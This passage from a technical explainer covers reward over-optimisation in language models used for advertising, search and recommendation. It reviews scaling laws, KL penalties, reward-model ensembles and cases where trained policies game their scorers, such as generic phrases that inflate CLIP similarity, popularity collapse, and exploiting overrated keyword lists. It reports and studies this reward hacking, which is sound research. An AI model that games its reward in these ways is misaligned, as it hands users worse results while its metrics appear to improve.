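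The trial measured clicks, not purchases. *RELATE* (2026), another system for writing advertisements, includes the conversion rate in its reward, along with text quality and diversity.

### Did AdLlama learn from its own advertisements?

Jiang and colleagues give no dates for the training data. Every text in the reward model's pairs came from the older tool, which relied entirely on texts that advertisers entered by hand. The 5.5 million examples used in the reinforcement learning stage were also written by people. Meta first released an AI writer to advertisers in November 2023, three months before the trial.

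The researchers describe their method as a single round of offline reinforcement learning, and they suggest learning from the performance of AI-written advertisements as a next step. AdLlama therefore had a training loop but no deployment loop, meaning that its own output did not shape the data it learned from. We can't tell from the trial what would happen if it did. Advertisers could still have pasted in machine-written text from elsewhere, and Meta's delivery system influenced which texts reached 2,000 views.

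### Learning from live tests without a reward model

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes CTOP, a method Alibaba used for product titles in its shopping advertisements. CTOP does not fit a separate reward model, because click data arrive slowly and are too noisy. It shows real shoppers machine-written titles alongside the human-written title for the same product. When a machine-written title gets a higher click-through rate than the human one, it becomes the preferred half of a DPO pair, with the human title as the rejected half.

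Every title in CTOP's training pairs has a click record, so the policy can't be rewarded for an untested title that a scorer overrates. But the policy itself, rather than a separate predictor, now has to generalise from those records, because the finished model writes titles for products that were never in the test.

The first attempt used 50,000 pairs, and the trained model's titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products. An untrained model with a simple prompt did so for 41.0%.

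Chen and colleagues blamed the scarcity of page views, since only a small fraction of the products got many views in two weeks of testing. At a click rate of 3%, a title with 100 views gets about three clicks, so one chance click can decide the comparison. To check this, they trained separate models on products with different numbers of views and tested them all on well-viewed products. The model trained on products with at most 100 views ordered 52.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 54.9% for 101 to 500 views and 57.6% for more than 500.

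The pairs may have added to the problem, because the preferred title is always machine-written and the rejected one is always human-written. The model can lower its DPO loss by learning to sound less like a human seller, whether or not that attracts clicks. Training left out the machine-written titles that lost to the human version, which could have corrected this.

For the next attempt the researchers changed how they produced the titles. The model now imitated five successful titles from other products, one at a time, and so wrote five different candidates. They tested a million candidates for 200,000 products on 5% of the platform's traffic, and collected 500,000 pairs. They also gave each pair a weight, which multiplies its contribution to the DPO loss:

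weight = 2.5 × (this title's lead ÷ the largest lead for the same product) × confidence

The lead is the difference in click-through rate between the machine-written title and the human one. To calculate the confidence term, Alibaba ran a second test alongside the main one, with the same titles and amount of traffic. Confidence is 1 if the machine-written title won both tests and 0.5 if it won only the main one.

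Suppose three titles for a kettle beat the human title by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points. Their weights before the confidence term are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5. If the first title loses in the duplicate test and the other two win again, its weight falls to 1.25, the same as the second title's.

The formula divides by the largest lead for the same product, so a kettle's only winning title gets the full 2.5 even if it led by only 0.01 points. The largest leads are also the most likely to be partly due to luck. The duplicate test catches some of these cases, but a title no better than the human one will still win the duplicate about half the time.

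Chen and colleagues then compared several versions on a million new products, again in live tests against human titles.

| Version | Products where it beat the human title | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the best title for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO without weights | 56.0% | +3.48% |
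| DPO with confidence weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO with both weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

The weights account for only 4.2 points of the improvement in win rate. Unweighted DPO had already improved from 42.1% to 56.0%, presumably because it had ten times as many pairs and better candidates to learn from.

Alibaba has used the trained model on its full traffic since late 2024. The gain over human titles was smaller there, with clicks up 1.11% and advertising revenue per thousand views up 1.02%. The two tests covered different traffic and placements, which may explain some of the difference. The revenue gain doesn't necessarily mean that shoppers bought more, because advertisers may pay by the click.

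Unlike AdLlama, CTOP also completed one round of the deployment loop by training the next model on shoppers' responses to machine-written titles. This round was fairly safe because titles were assigned at random, so a title didn't need to have done well already to get views.

### One reward for a whole batch

Microsoft's AdNanny receives one reward for a whole batch of outputs, whereas each text in the earlier examples had its own score or click record. *AdNanny* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 671-billion-parameter model, based on DeepSeek-R1, that does background work for Bing's advertising system. The model labels how relevant advertisements are, summarises users' interests, and writes search queries that should lead to a given advertisement. It is too slow to run while a user waits, so other models use its output later.

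After supervised fine-tuning, AdNanny goes through a reinforcement learning stage that works as follows. The model writes a batch of queries or user profiles. Microsoft feeds them into a copy of its advertising pipeline in which all the downstream models are frozen, and measures how the result changes. For retrieval, the measure is usually recall. For ranking, it is the click-through rate predicted by the frozen click model. Every output j in the batch then gets the same reward:

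r_j = g(M_with − M_base)

M_with is the measure with the new outputs, M_base is the measure without them, and the function g converts the difference into a reward.

A sensible query that finds only advertisements Bing would have found anyway adds nothing to recall. Scoring each query separately could still reward it, but rewarding the change in recall does not. The drawback is that the reward doesn't show which outputs caused the change.

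This example uses two batches of four queries and assumes, for simplicity, that the queries' effects on recall, in percentage points, add up and that g leaves the number unchanged.

| Batch | Effect of each query | Reward for every query | Reward minus the average of the two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.3, +0.1, −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| B | +0.7, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Training makes the most useful of the eight queries, which is in batch B, less likely and the most harmful, which is in batch A, more likely.

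These errors average out over enough batches, because a good query raises the reward of any batch it lands in, but this can be slow. In a batch of 64 queries with independent effects of similar size, the combined effect of the other 63 varies about eight times as much as the effect of any one query. A given kind of query would have to appear in about 63 batches before that noise averaged down to the size of a single query's typical effect. Microsoft could get a cleaner signal by removing each query in turn and measuring again, but this would require 64 more runs of the pipeline per batch.

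Hu and colleagues use what they call a GRPO-style objective with a KL penalty, but they don't write it out or specify which outputs it compares. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from the reward of each output in the group. If the group were the batch itself, every output's reward would equal the average, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the reward. The method can therefore work only if it compares outputs from different batches.

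Hu and colleagues report no separate test of the reinforcement learning stage, such as a comparison of the model before and after it, and no figures for the recall or predicted clicks that the stage was meant to raise. Their experiments compare AdNanny with GPT-4o on labelling and with the public DeepSeek-R1 on writing queries, where AdNanny's relevance score was 53.65 against 39.33. Supervised fine-tuning on advertising data could account for all of that gain. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning stage optimises existing offline metrics and doesn't directly model long-term value to users.

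## Why does raising the reward eventually stop helping?

Suppose the shop's language model writes 100 advertisements for the parka, and the shop runs the one with the highest reward. The reward is the advertisement's true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the winner has a reward of about 3.5 but a true quality of only about 1.8. If the reward had no noise, the winner's average quality would be about 2.5.

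The noise averages zero over all 100 texts, but picking the highest reward favours texts whose noise happened to be high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality X and noise Z are independent and normal with mean zero, a text with reward r has an expected quality of

r · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, half the reward is real. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter would be.

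Noise of this kind makes the reward overstate the quality of the selected texts, but expected quality still rises with the reward, so further selection does no harm. Quality can fall if the errors are concentrated on bad texts. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary advertisements perfectly, but one output in 1,000 is a bare list of keywords with a true quality of −2. The reward model gives that list a 5 because its training log contained no keyword lists. The table compares this flaw with random noise.

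| Candidates | Random noise: reward of winner | Random noise: true quality | Overrated lists: reward of winner | Overrated lists: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The reward rises with the number of candidates throughout the table. With 100 candidates, the flawed reward model beats the noisy one. With 1,000, the text it selects is about as good for the shop as one picked at random, and with 10,000 the selected text is almost always a keyword list.

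A check on 1,000 ordinary outputs would turn up about one mistake, so this reward model would look excellent. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that accuracy on test pairs may not predict how useful a reward model is for selection or training. They also find that many reward models still generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs.

Reinforcement learning makes unfamiliar inputs more likely. Best-of-n selection can only choose among texts the original model would write, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly shifts the policy towards its own highest-scoring texts. After enough updates, the policy may write texts that resemble nothing in the log.

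These are examples of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides the effect into four categories. It is *regressional* when selection picks up noise, as with the 100 advertisements, and *extremal* when optimisation reaches unusual outputs on which the reward no longer tracks quality, as with the keyword lists. It is *causal* when the reward depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, coat advertisements that mention Christmas may get more clicks because they run in December, but adding "Christmas" to a July advertisement won't bring it more clicks. It is *adversarial* when the policy manipulates the reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their results might not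 hold for stronger ones.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Tracking true quality through a training run takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a *gold reward model*, which had six billion parameters and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked how the gold score changed.

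The distance d between the policy and the starting model is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from that model. The square root makes sense because raising the average of a normally distributed reward by δ standard deviations requires a divergence of at least δ²/2, so the largest achievable gain is proportional to d. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 100 texts gives a d of about 1.9.

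The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b · ln d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain is 1 at d = 1 and 1.4 at d = 2. It peaks at about 1.8 near d = 4.5, then falls to 1.3 at d = 8 and to zero near d = 12.2. Beyond that point, the trained model is worse than the one the company started with, even though the proxy's score has risen throughout.

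Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion candidates, so a company using best-of-n with this reward model would run out of computing power long before reaching that point.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula hasn't been tested this way at that scale, and it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

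They attribute the shortfall in *a* mainly to regressional effects and *b* mainly to extremal ones. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

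### Confirmation and revision

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it under PPO with a different family of models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point. If those conditions hold, a company that has passed the peak can't expect more candidates to restore quality.

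Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, because the policy's own probabilities still imply a reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this implied reward departs from what people want as the KL divergence grows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under these methods. This fits the 2022 results, in which larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, if we treat the policy as its own reward model.

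The 2022 study had no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The policy's possible improvement is limited by its distance K from the starting model and by how much information the comparisons contain about which texts are good. Once K reaches about ln M, moving further brings no benefit and risks exploiting errors in the reward.

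Extra data helps slowly because of the logarithm. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. Increasing M further to 7 million, the number of pairs used for Meta's ad-writing model, adds another 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and found the number of candidates at which the gold score peaked. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest proxy, and ln M explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies, the difference between the two was also small but was statistically significant. Both fit the results clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M.

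This law explains why gains stop, but not why they reverse. Its formula levels off and never falls because it describes the best that any policy could do with the data. It also has not been tested with policy training or human preferences, since the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the square-root rule with an exact limit on the reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence. The square-root rule is correct for normally distributed rewards, but not in general. In the paper's tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A builder who knows what KL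 divergence is safe for one method therefore knows little about what is safe for another.

### What does a KL penalty guarantee?

Because quality falls when the policy moves too far from its starting point, training can include a penalty on distance. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty helped no more than stopping training early. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same distance, and a larger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

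The weight on the KL penalty, β, still matters a great deal, because a smaller β amplifies the reward model's errors. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model multiplies each text's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates a text by ε, the error multiplies that text's probability by e^(ε/β) before rescaling. For an error of 1 point, that factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true quality from this factor, though they did not test the result on a flawed reward model.

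Rec-R1 and DeepRetrieval used a β of 0.001. At that value, a scoring error of 0.01 would produce the factor of 22,000 if training reached the optimum. Their rewards came from fixed formulas applied to known correct answers, so there was little scoring error for training to amplify. A shop that used the same β with a learned relevance score would take a much larger risk.

Even a strict limit on KL divergence may not prevent over-optimisation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and performing no better than it.

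The proof relies on rare texts with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one text in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such texts once in 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A policy that writes texts with errors above a million, once in a million attempts, gets a similar gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the errors were normally distributed, writing texts with an error above 10 once in ten attempts would also add at least 1, but the KL divergence would be about 5, because such texts are so improbable to begin with.

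The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A run that samples a dozen texts per prompt is unlikely to produce a one-in-a-billion text. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. An automated search for high-scoring strings found texts so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

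Kwa and colleagues also prove that true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. This seems to contradict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because errors and quality are not independent. The keyword lists are an example of such dependence. Their error is never more than 7 points, so the tail is as light as possible, but the error occurs only on bad texts.

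A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. NDCG and a predicted click probability both lie between 0 and 1, so they can't produce unlimited rewards. A ratio of scores, like the one in TikTok's query rewriter, could become extremely large if its denominator can come close to zero. Capping the reward fixes that, but if a few very large orders bring in much of a shop's revenue, a capped reward wrongly treats them like ordinary ones.

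### Using several reward models

If each reward model makes different mistakes, a text that gets an undeserved high score from one shouldn't get one from all of them. Suppose five reward models score a keyword list at 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all five score a decent advertisement at 1.5. The list has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score instead gives the list 1, so the advertisement wins. Another method is to subtract a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the list gets 0.88, while the advertisement stays at 1.5 because its scores don't vary.

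In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that all three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula, which lowers the reward where the reward models are uncertain. Choosing among the rules therefore mostly means deciding how pessimistic to be.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these rules in a copy of the 2022 set-up. They trained five reward models from the same base model on the same data, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

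Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold score, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

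Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences from real people. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 texts, they disagreed more than half the time.

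That diversity improved the results of one best-of-n test on summaries. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble whose models differed in their pretraining reached 90%. The ensembles with different pretraining also declined the least under reinforcement learning.

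The models in the ensemble still shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were written as lists, but after the researchers trained an assistant against the ensemble, roughly half of its answers were, although the people who supplied the preferences hadn't favoured lists. Every model in the ensemble rewarded lists, so combining their scores couldn't correct the error.

The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues judged the results with a gold reward model, so any mistake it shared with the proxies would have counted as real quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a general language model not trained on them. The language model's scores showed more decline than the larger reward model's.

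Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of adding models. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a matching result for training. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, including the average reward model's mistakes.

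Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all five reward models give a text a 5, the text may be excellent, or all five may be wrong in the same way. Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning, but checking for a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a live test.

A company can't rely on a bigger reward model either. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of good and subtly flawed answers, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

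### Do these laws apply to rankers?

The curves above all come from models that score chat answers, summaries or other general text. None of these studies measured a curve for a ranker, so a shop can't use them to work out how far it can safely train a query rewriter. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' offline study of revised advertisements, which shows a similar rise and fall but has only three points on the curve and uses another model as the judge.

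The general shape of the curve should carry over wherever a learned score supplies the reward, but the coefficients may not. Selecting for a high score will favour texts that the scorer overrates, whether they are chat answers or product listings, and a click predictor can also encounter texts unlike its training data.

One reason is that KL divergence measures changes in text, while a rewriter affects shoppers only through the products it retrieves. BM25 ignores word order, so "hooded down parka" and "parka down hooded" return the same list. A policy that switches from one to the other may increase KL divergence a lot without changing the results. Replacing "coat" with "boots" could increase it no more than that, yet change every product. Gao and colleagues make the same general point about KL, but the problem is especially awkward for search.

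The catalogue also limits the damage in designs like JD.com's, where a rewrite's wording affects the relevance score only through the products it retrieves. The policy can still exploit products that the relevance model overrates, but it can't add new ones. A model that writes advertisements has no such limit, so its situation is much closer to a chatbot's.

When the reward is NDCG against a fixed list of right answers, there is no learned scorer to over-optimise, but the language model can still fit the listed products too closely and do worse on new queries. Gao and colleagues regard such overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, but their formulas describe errors in reward models, so there is no particular reason to expect a and b to describe gaps in a product list.

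A shop could measure its own curve by training the rewriter against the ranker's score well past the usual stopping point, saving checkpoints along the way, and having people grade the product lists from each one without knowing which checkpoint produced them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests looking for a step at which the reward rises and the independent grade falls. It also notes that some failures never show this sign, because a model may exploit the reward from the start or raise it without changing quality at all. The shop would therefore also need to grade the untrained rewriter's lists to check whether training raises the grades at all.

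## Which weaknesses of the scoring model do language models exploit?

Suppose the shop searches its product photographs with CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into vectors and ranks the images by their similarity to the query. If the shop rewards its rewriter for the similarity between the rewritten query and the right photograph, the rewriter can raise its reward by writing text whose vector is close to those of photographs in general.

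In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn Chinese captions into English queries for a frozen CLIP model. The average similarity between query and target rose throughout training, but recall@1, the share of queries that put the target first, fell sharply. The queries had filled up with phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood", which suit almost any photograph.

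Here is an invented example with three photographs, in which the parka is the right answer.

| Rewrite | Ski jacket | Parka | Raincoat | Similarity reward | Rank reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "warm winter coat" | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "warm winter coat, real-world environment" | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0 |
| "hooded down parka" | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1 |

The generic words raise every similarity by 0.06 and leave the order unchanged. But this rewrite has the highest similarity reward, so GRPO would give it an advantage of 1.22. The third rewrite, the only one that puts the parka first, would get an advantage of 0.

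Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting each image's vector z into the average vector of all images, μ, and the image's own difference from it, z̃. The similarity of a query q to an image is then

q · z = q · μ + q · z̃

In the table, q · μ is the average of a row's three similarities. Because it is the same for every image in the row, only an image's lead over that average affects the ranking. The generic words raise the average from 0.24 to 0.30, but the parka's lead stays at 0.01. With "hooded down parka", the average is only 0.22 and the lead is 0.06.

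In the real training run, recall fell instead of staying level, probably because CLIP scales every query vector to the same length. When a query points more towards the average photograph, the part of its vector that distinguishes one photograph from another gets smaller.

The repair was to reward the target's rank r among the N candidates:

reward = 1 − 2(r − 1) / (N − 1)

With this reward and one version of CLIP, recall@1 on the Chinese captions was 58.0%, compared with 52.1% for an untrained rewriter. Across five benchmarks, recall@10 rose by an average of 4.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the version of CLIP. The method requires a known right answer for every training query, and the reward barely distinguishes between the top ranks. Among 1,000 photographs, moving the target from second place to first adds 0.002 to the reward, while moving it from 500th to 400th adds 0.2.

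### Products that score well for everyone

Part of a recommender's score can also mislead training. Li, Li and colleagues (*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, 2026) trained a language model to recommend products by generating their identifiers. The reward was the score that SASRec, a frozen conventional recommender, gave the product for that user.

On Amazon beauty products, this training barely changed accuracy, with the user's next purchase appearing in the top ten for 8.51% of users before it and 8.43% after. But across the 15,750 test users, the number of different products that the model ranked first fell from 1,317 to 837. On sports products, that number fell from 840 to 169, and accuracy fell from 4.73% to 4.18%.

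When SASRec ranked the beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different products first, so its own recommendations are not as narrow as the language model's. The language model's recommendations narrow because every individual score includes the product's average score across all users. Suppose a popular shampoo scores 8 for one shopper and 7.5 on average, while a nail file scores 7 for her and 3 on average. The reward is higher for the shampoo, although the nail file suits this shopper unusually well. Training on other users also favours the shampoo, so those updates add up, while the personal parts of the scores push the model towards different products for different users.

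To test this, Li and colleagues trained on the average scores alone, and only 32 beauty products ranked first for anyone. They then subtracted each product's average from its score, which would give the shampoo 0.5 and the nail file 4. This raised the number of beauty products ranked first to 1,830, from 837 with unadjusted scores. For sports products, the number rose from 169 to 699, and to 1,652 when they also divided by the spread of each product's scores. Making the KL penalty ten times stronger only raised the beauty count from 837 to 847.

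More variety isn't always better for shoppers. Subtracting the averages lowered accuracy on beauty products to 8.13%, since people often buy popular products next. The case for correcting the reward is stronger when the shopper's next purchase was moderately popular. The uncorrected reward made the model worse at finding those purchases on both datasets, and the version that also divided by the spread found more of them.

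### When the language model is the recommender

SASRec was a separate model whose scores a language model could exploit. Recommenders trained with DPO instead use a reward implied by their own probabilities, and *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) warns that this reward can rise while the recommendations get worse.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) reports the same pattern, in which the training objective improved while the recommendations stalled or got worse. The paper attributes this to training that focuses too narrowly on a small set of comparisons. Its proposed fix, SIRIUS, adds signals that help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones, and it improved recommendations on several benchmarks. Because no separate ranker supplies the score, the weakness lies in the choice of comparisons, and a better ranker would not fix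 it.

*Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a closely related failure happens in a version of DPO that compares the item a user chose with several rejected items at once. The loss falls when the chosen item's log-probability rises relative to the average for the rejected items. Suppose there are ten rejected items, and the model already rates nine of them far below the chosen one. If training lowers the log-probability of each of those nine by 2 and raises the tenth's by 3, the average falls by 1.5. The loss also falls, even though the tenth item may now outrank the chosen one.

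In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, the loss kept falling while the share of rejected items that the model rated at least as highly as the chosen one grew from 6.3% to 7.6%. To fix this, their method trains on the rejected items that outrank the chosen one or, if there are none, on the group of rejected items that comes closest to it. It also adjusts the strength of the KL constraint for each item. The method improved accuracy on music, book and game recommendations.

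Sometimes the comparisons used in training are wrong. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained recommenders with GRPO on shopping data that record only one next purchase per user. Training therefore penalises every other product the model samples, including products that similar shoppers went on to buy. On office products, NDCG@10 rose from 11.59 to 12.55, but the share of users whose next purchase appeared in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. That drop matters when the model passes hundreds of candidates to a ranker. Adding a loss term that preserves the original order of products outside the sample recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost and kept the NDCG@10 gain.

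### Copying the user's query

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite users' queries, rewarding it with the NDCG@10 of the neural retriever BGE. When prompted to keep the query if it couldn't improve it, the model returned the query unchanged about half the time.

Copying the original query is a safe choice because BGE already does well with it, as in the DeepRetrieval tests, and a sensible rewording can lower the score. Suppose three of four outputs copy a query that scores 0.66 and the fourth is a rewrite that scores 0.40. GRPO gives each copy an advantage of 0.58 and the rewrite an advantage of −1.73. Once all the outputs are copies, their scores are equal and the model stops learning from that query.

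The repair combined a new prompt that encouraged the model to explore with a penalty that reduced the reward for an exact copy. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The original queries scored 0.663 on this set.

| Training | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
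| The same prompt with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The prompt produced all of the gain. The penalty made copying even rarer, but NDCG fell slightly. A penalty of 0.02 gives a copy a lower reward than any rewrite that loses less than 0.02 of NDCG. It also applies only to exact copies, so the model can avoid it by adding a comma. If three copies and a version with an extra comma all score 0.66, the penalty lowers the copies to 0.64 and GRPO gives the version with the comma an advantage of 1.73.

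Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the rewriter copies the original query, but that label is doubtful. A copied query gives users the same results they would have had without the rewriter, and its NDCG accurately measures those results. The model does stop searching for a better query, but that is a fault only if one exists.

Rewriting queries with a language model often does not improve retrieval. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, Kotte (2026) had a language model rewrite queries for three benchmarks, using BGE and a second neural retriever. Rewriting lowered NDCG@10 by an average of 9.0% on questions about personal finance. It raised the score by 5.1% on questions about COVID-19, but that gain is uncertain because there were only 50 queries. It made no significant difference on scientific claims.

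One finance question was about transferring stock into a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The rewriter changed "transfer" to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and NDCG fell from 1 to 0. On the COVID-19 questions, replacing "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the usual term in the documents, raised one query's score from 0.32 to 0.87.

With the second retriever, rewriting made 35% of the finance queries worse and 19% better, and left the rest about the same. Copying the original query would therefore have worked about as well or better for four queries in five. Kotte's rewriter had no training from the retriever, so a trained one might do better. But a penalty on every copy would push even a well-trained rewriter to change queries it should leave alone.

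Predicting which queries to leave alone is also difficult. Kotte trained a classifier to spot harmful rewrites, but it did little better than chance, even with information from the relevant documents, which a live system wouldn't have. Using it to choose between the original query and the rewrite was no better than never rewriting. Perfect choices would have raised NDCG on the finance questions only from 0.500 to 0.530. A shop could reasonably let the model copy the original query, encourage it to try alternatives during training, and turn the rewriter off for kinds of query where it doesn't help.

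### Telling exploitation from useful adaptation

A rewriter should adapt to its ranker, so unusual text does not prove exploitation. The fake reviews written for BLAIR looked absurd but retrieved the right products. The shop needs to know whether shoppers get better results when the reward rises.

Replacing the ranker shows whether an improvement carries over, as it did when Wu and colleagues gave their summaries to PaLM-2. If the improvement does not carry over, the result is harder to interpret, because the fake reviews would probably fail too. An improvement that does carry over can still be misleading if both rankers share a weakness. When Li and colleagues trained on scores from four kinds of recommender, across two datasets and two ways of identifying products, the variety of top recommendations shrank in all 16 combinations.

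In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, checking the results against **relevance labels not used in training** exposed the generic words, because recall fell while similarity rose. However, these labels can have the same gaps as the training labels, and some measures miss losses. Top-ten accuracy on beauty products barely changed despite the loss of 480 top-ranked products, and NDCG@10 rose while Chen and colleagues' model was losing purchases further down the list.

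**Human judges** can give credit to a suitable product that the labels omit. They should grade the products a rewritten query retrieves as well as its wording, since how fluent a query is may not show how well it works. Zhang and colleagues inspected rewrites for 100 queries and found faults such as endless repetition or mixed languages in 14% before training and 3% after. Judges may misjudge what a shopper meant, and if they see only one shopper's list at a time, they can't tell that thousands of others are getting the same shampoo.

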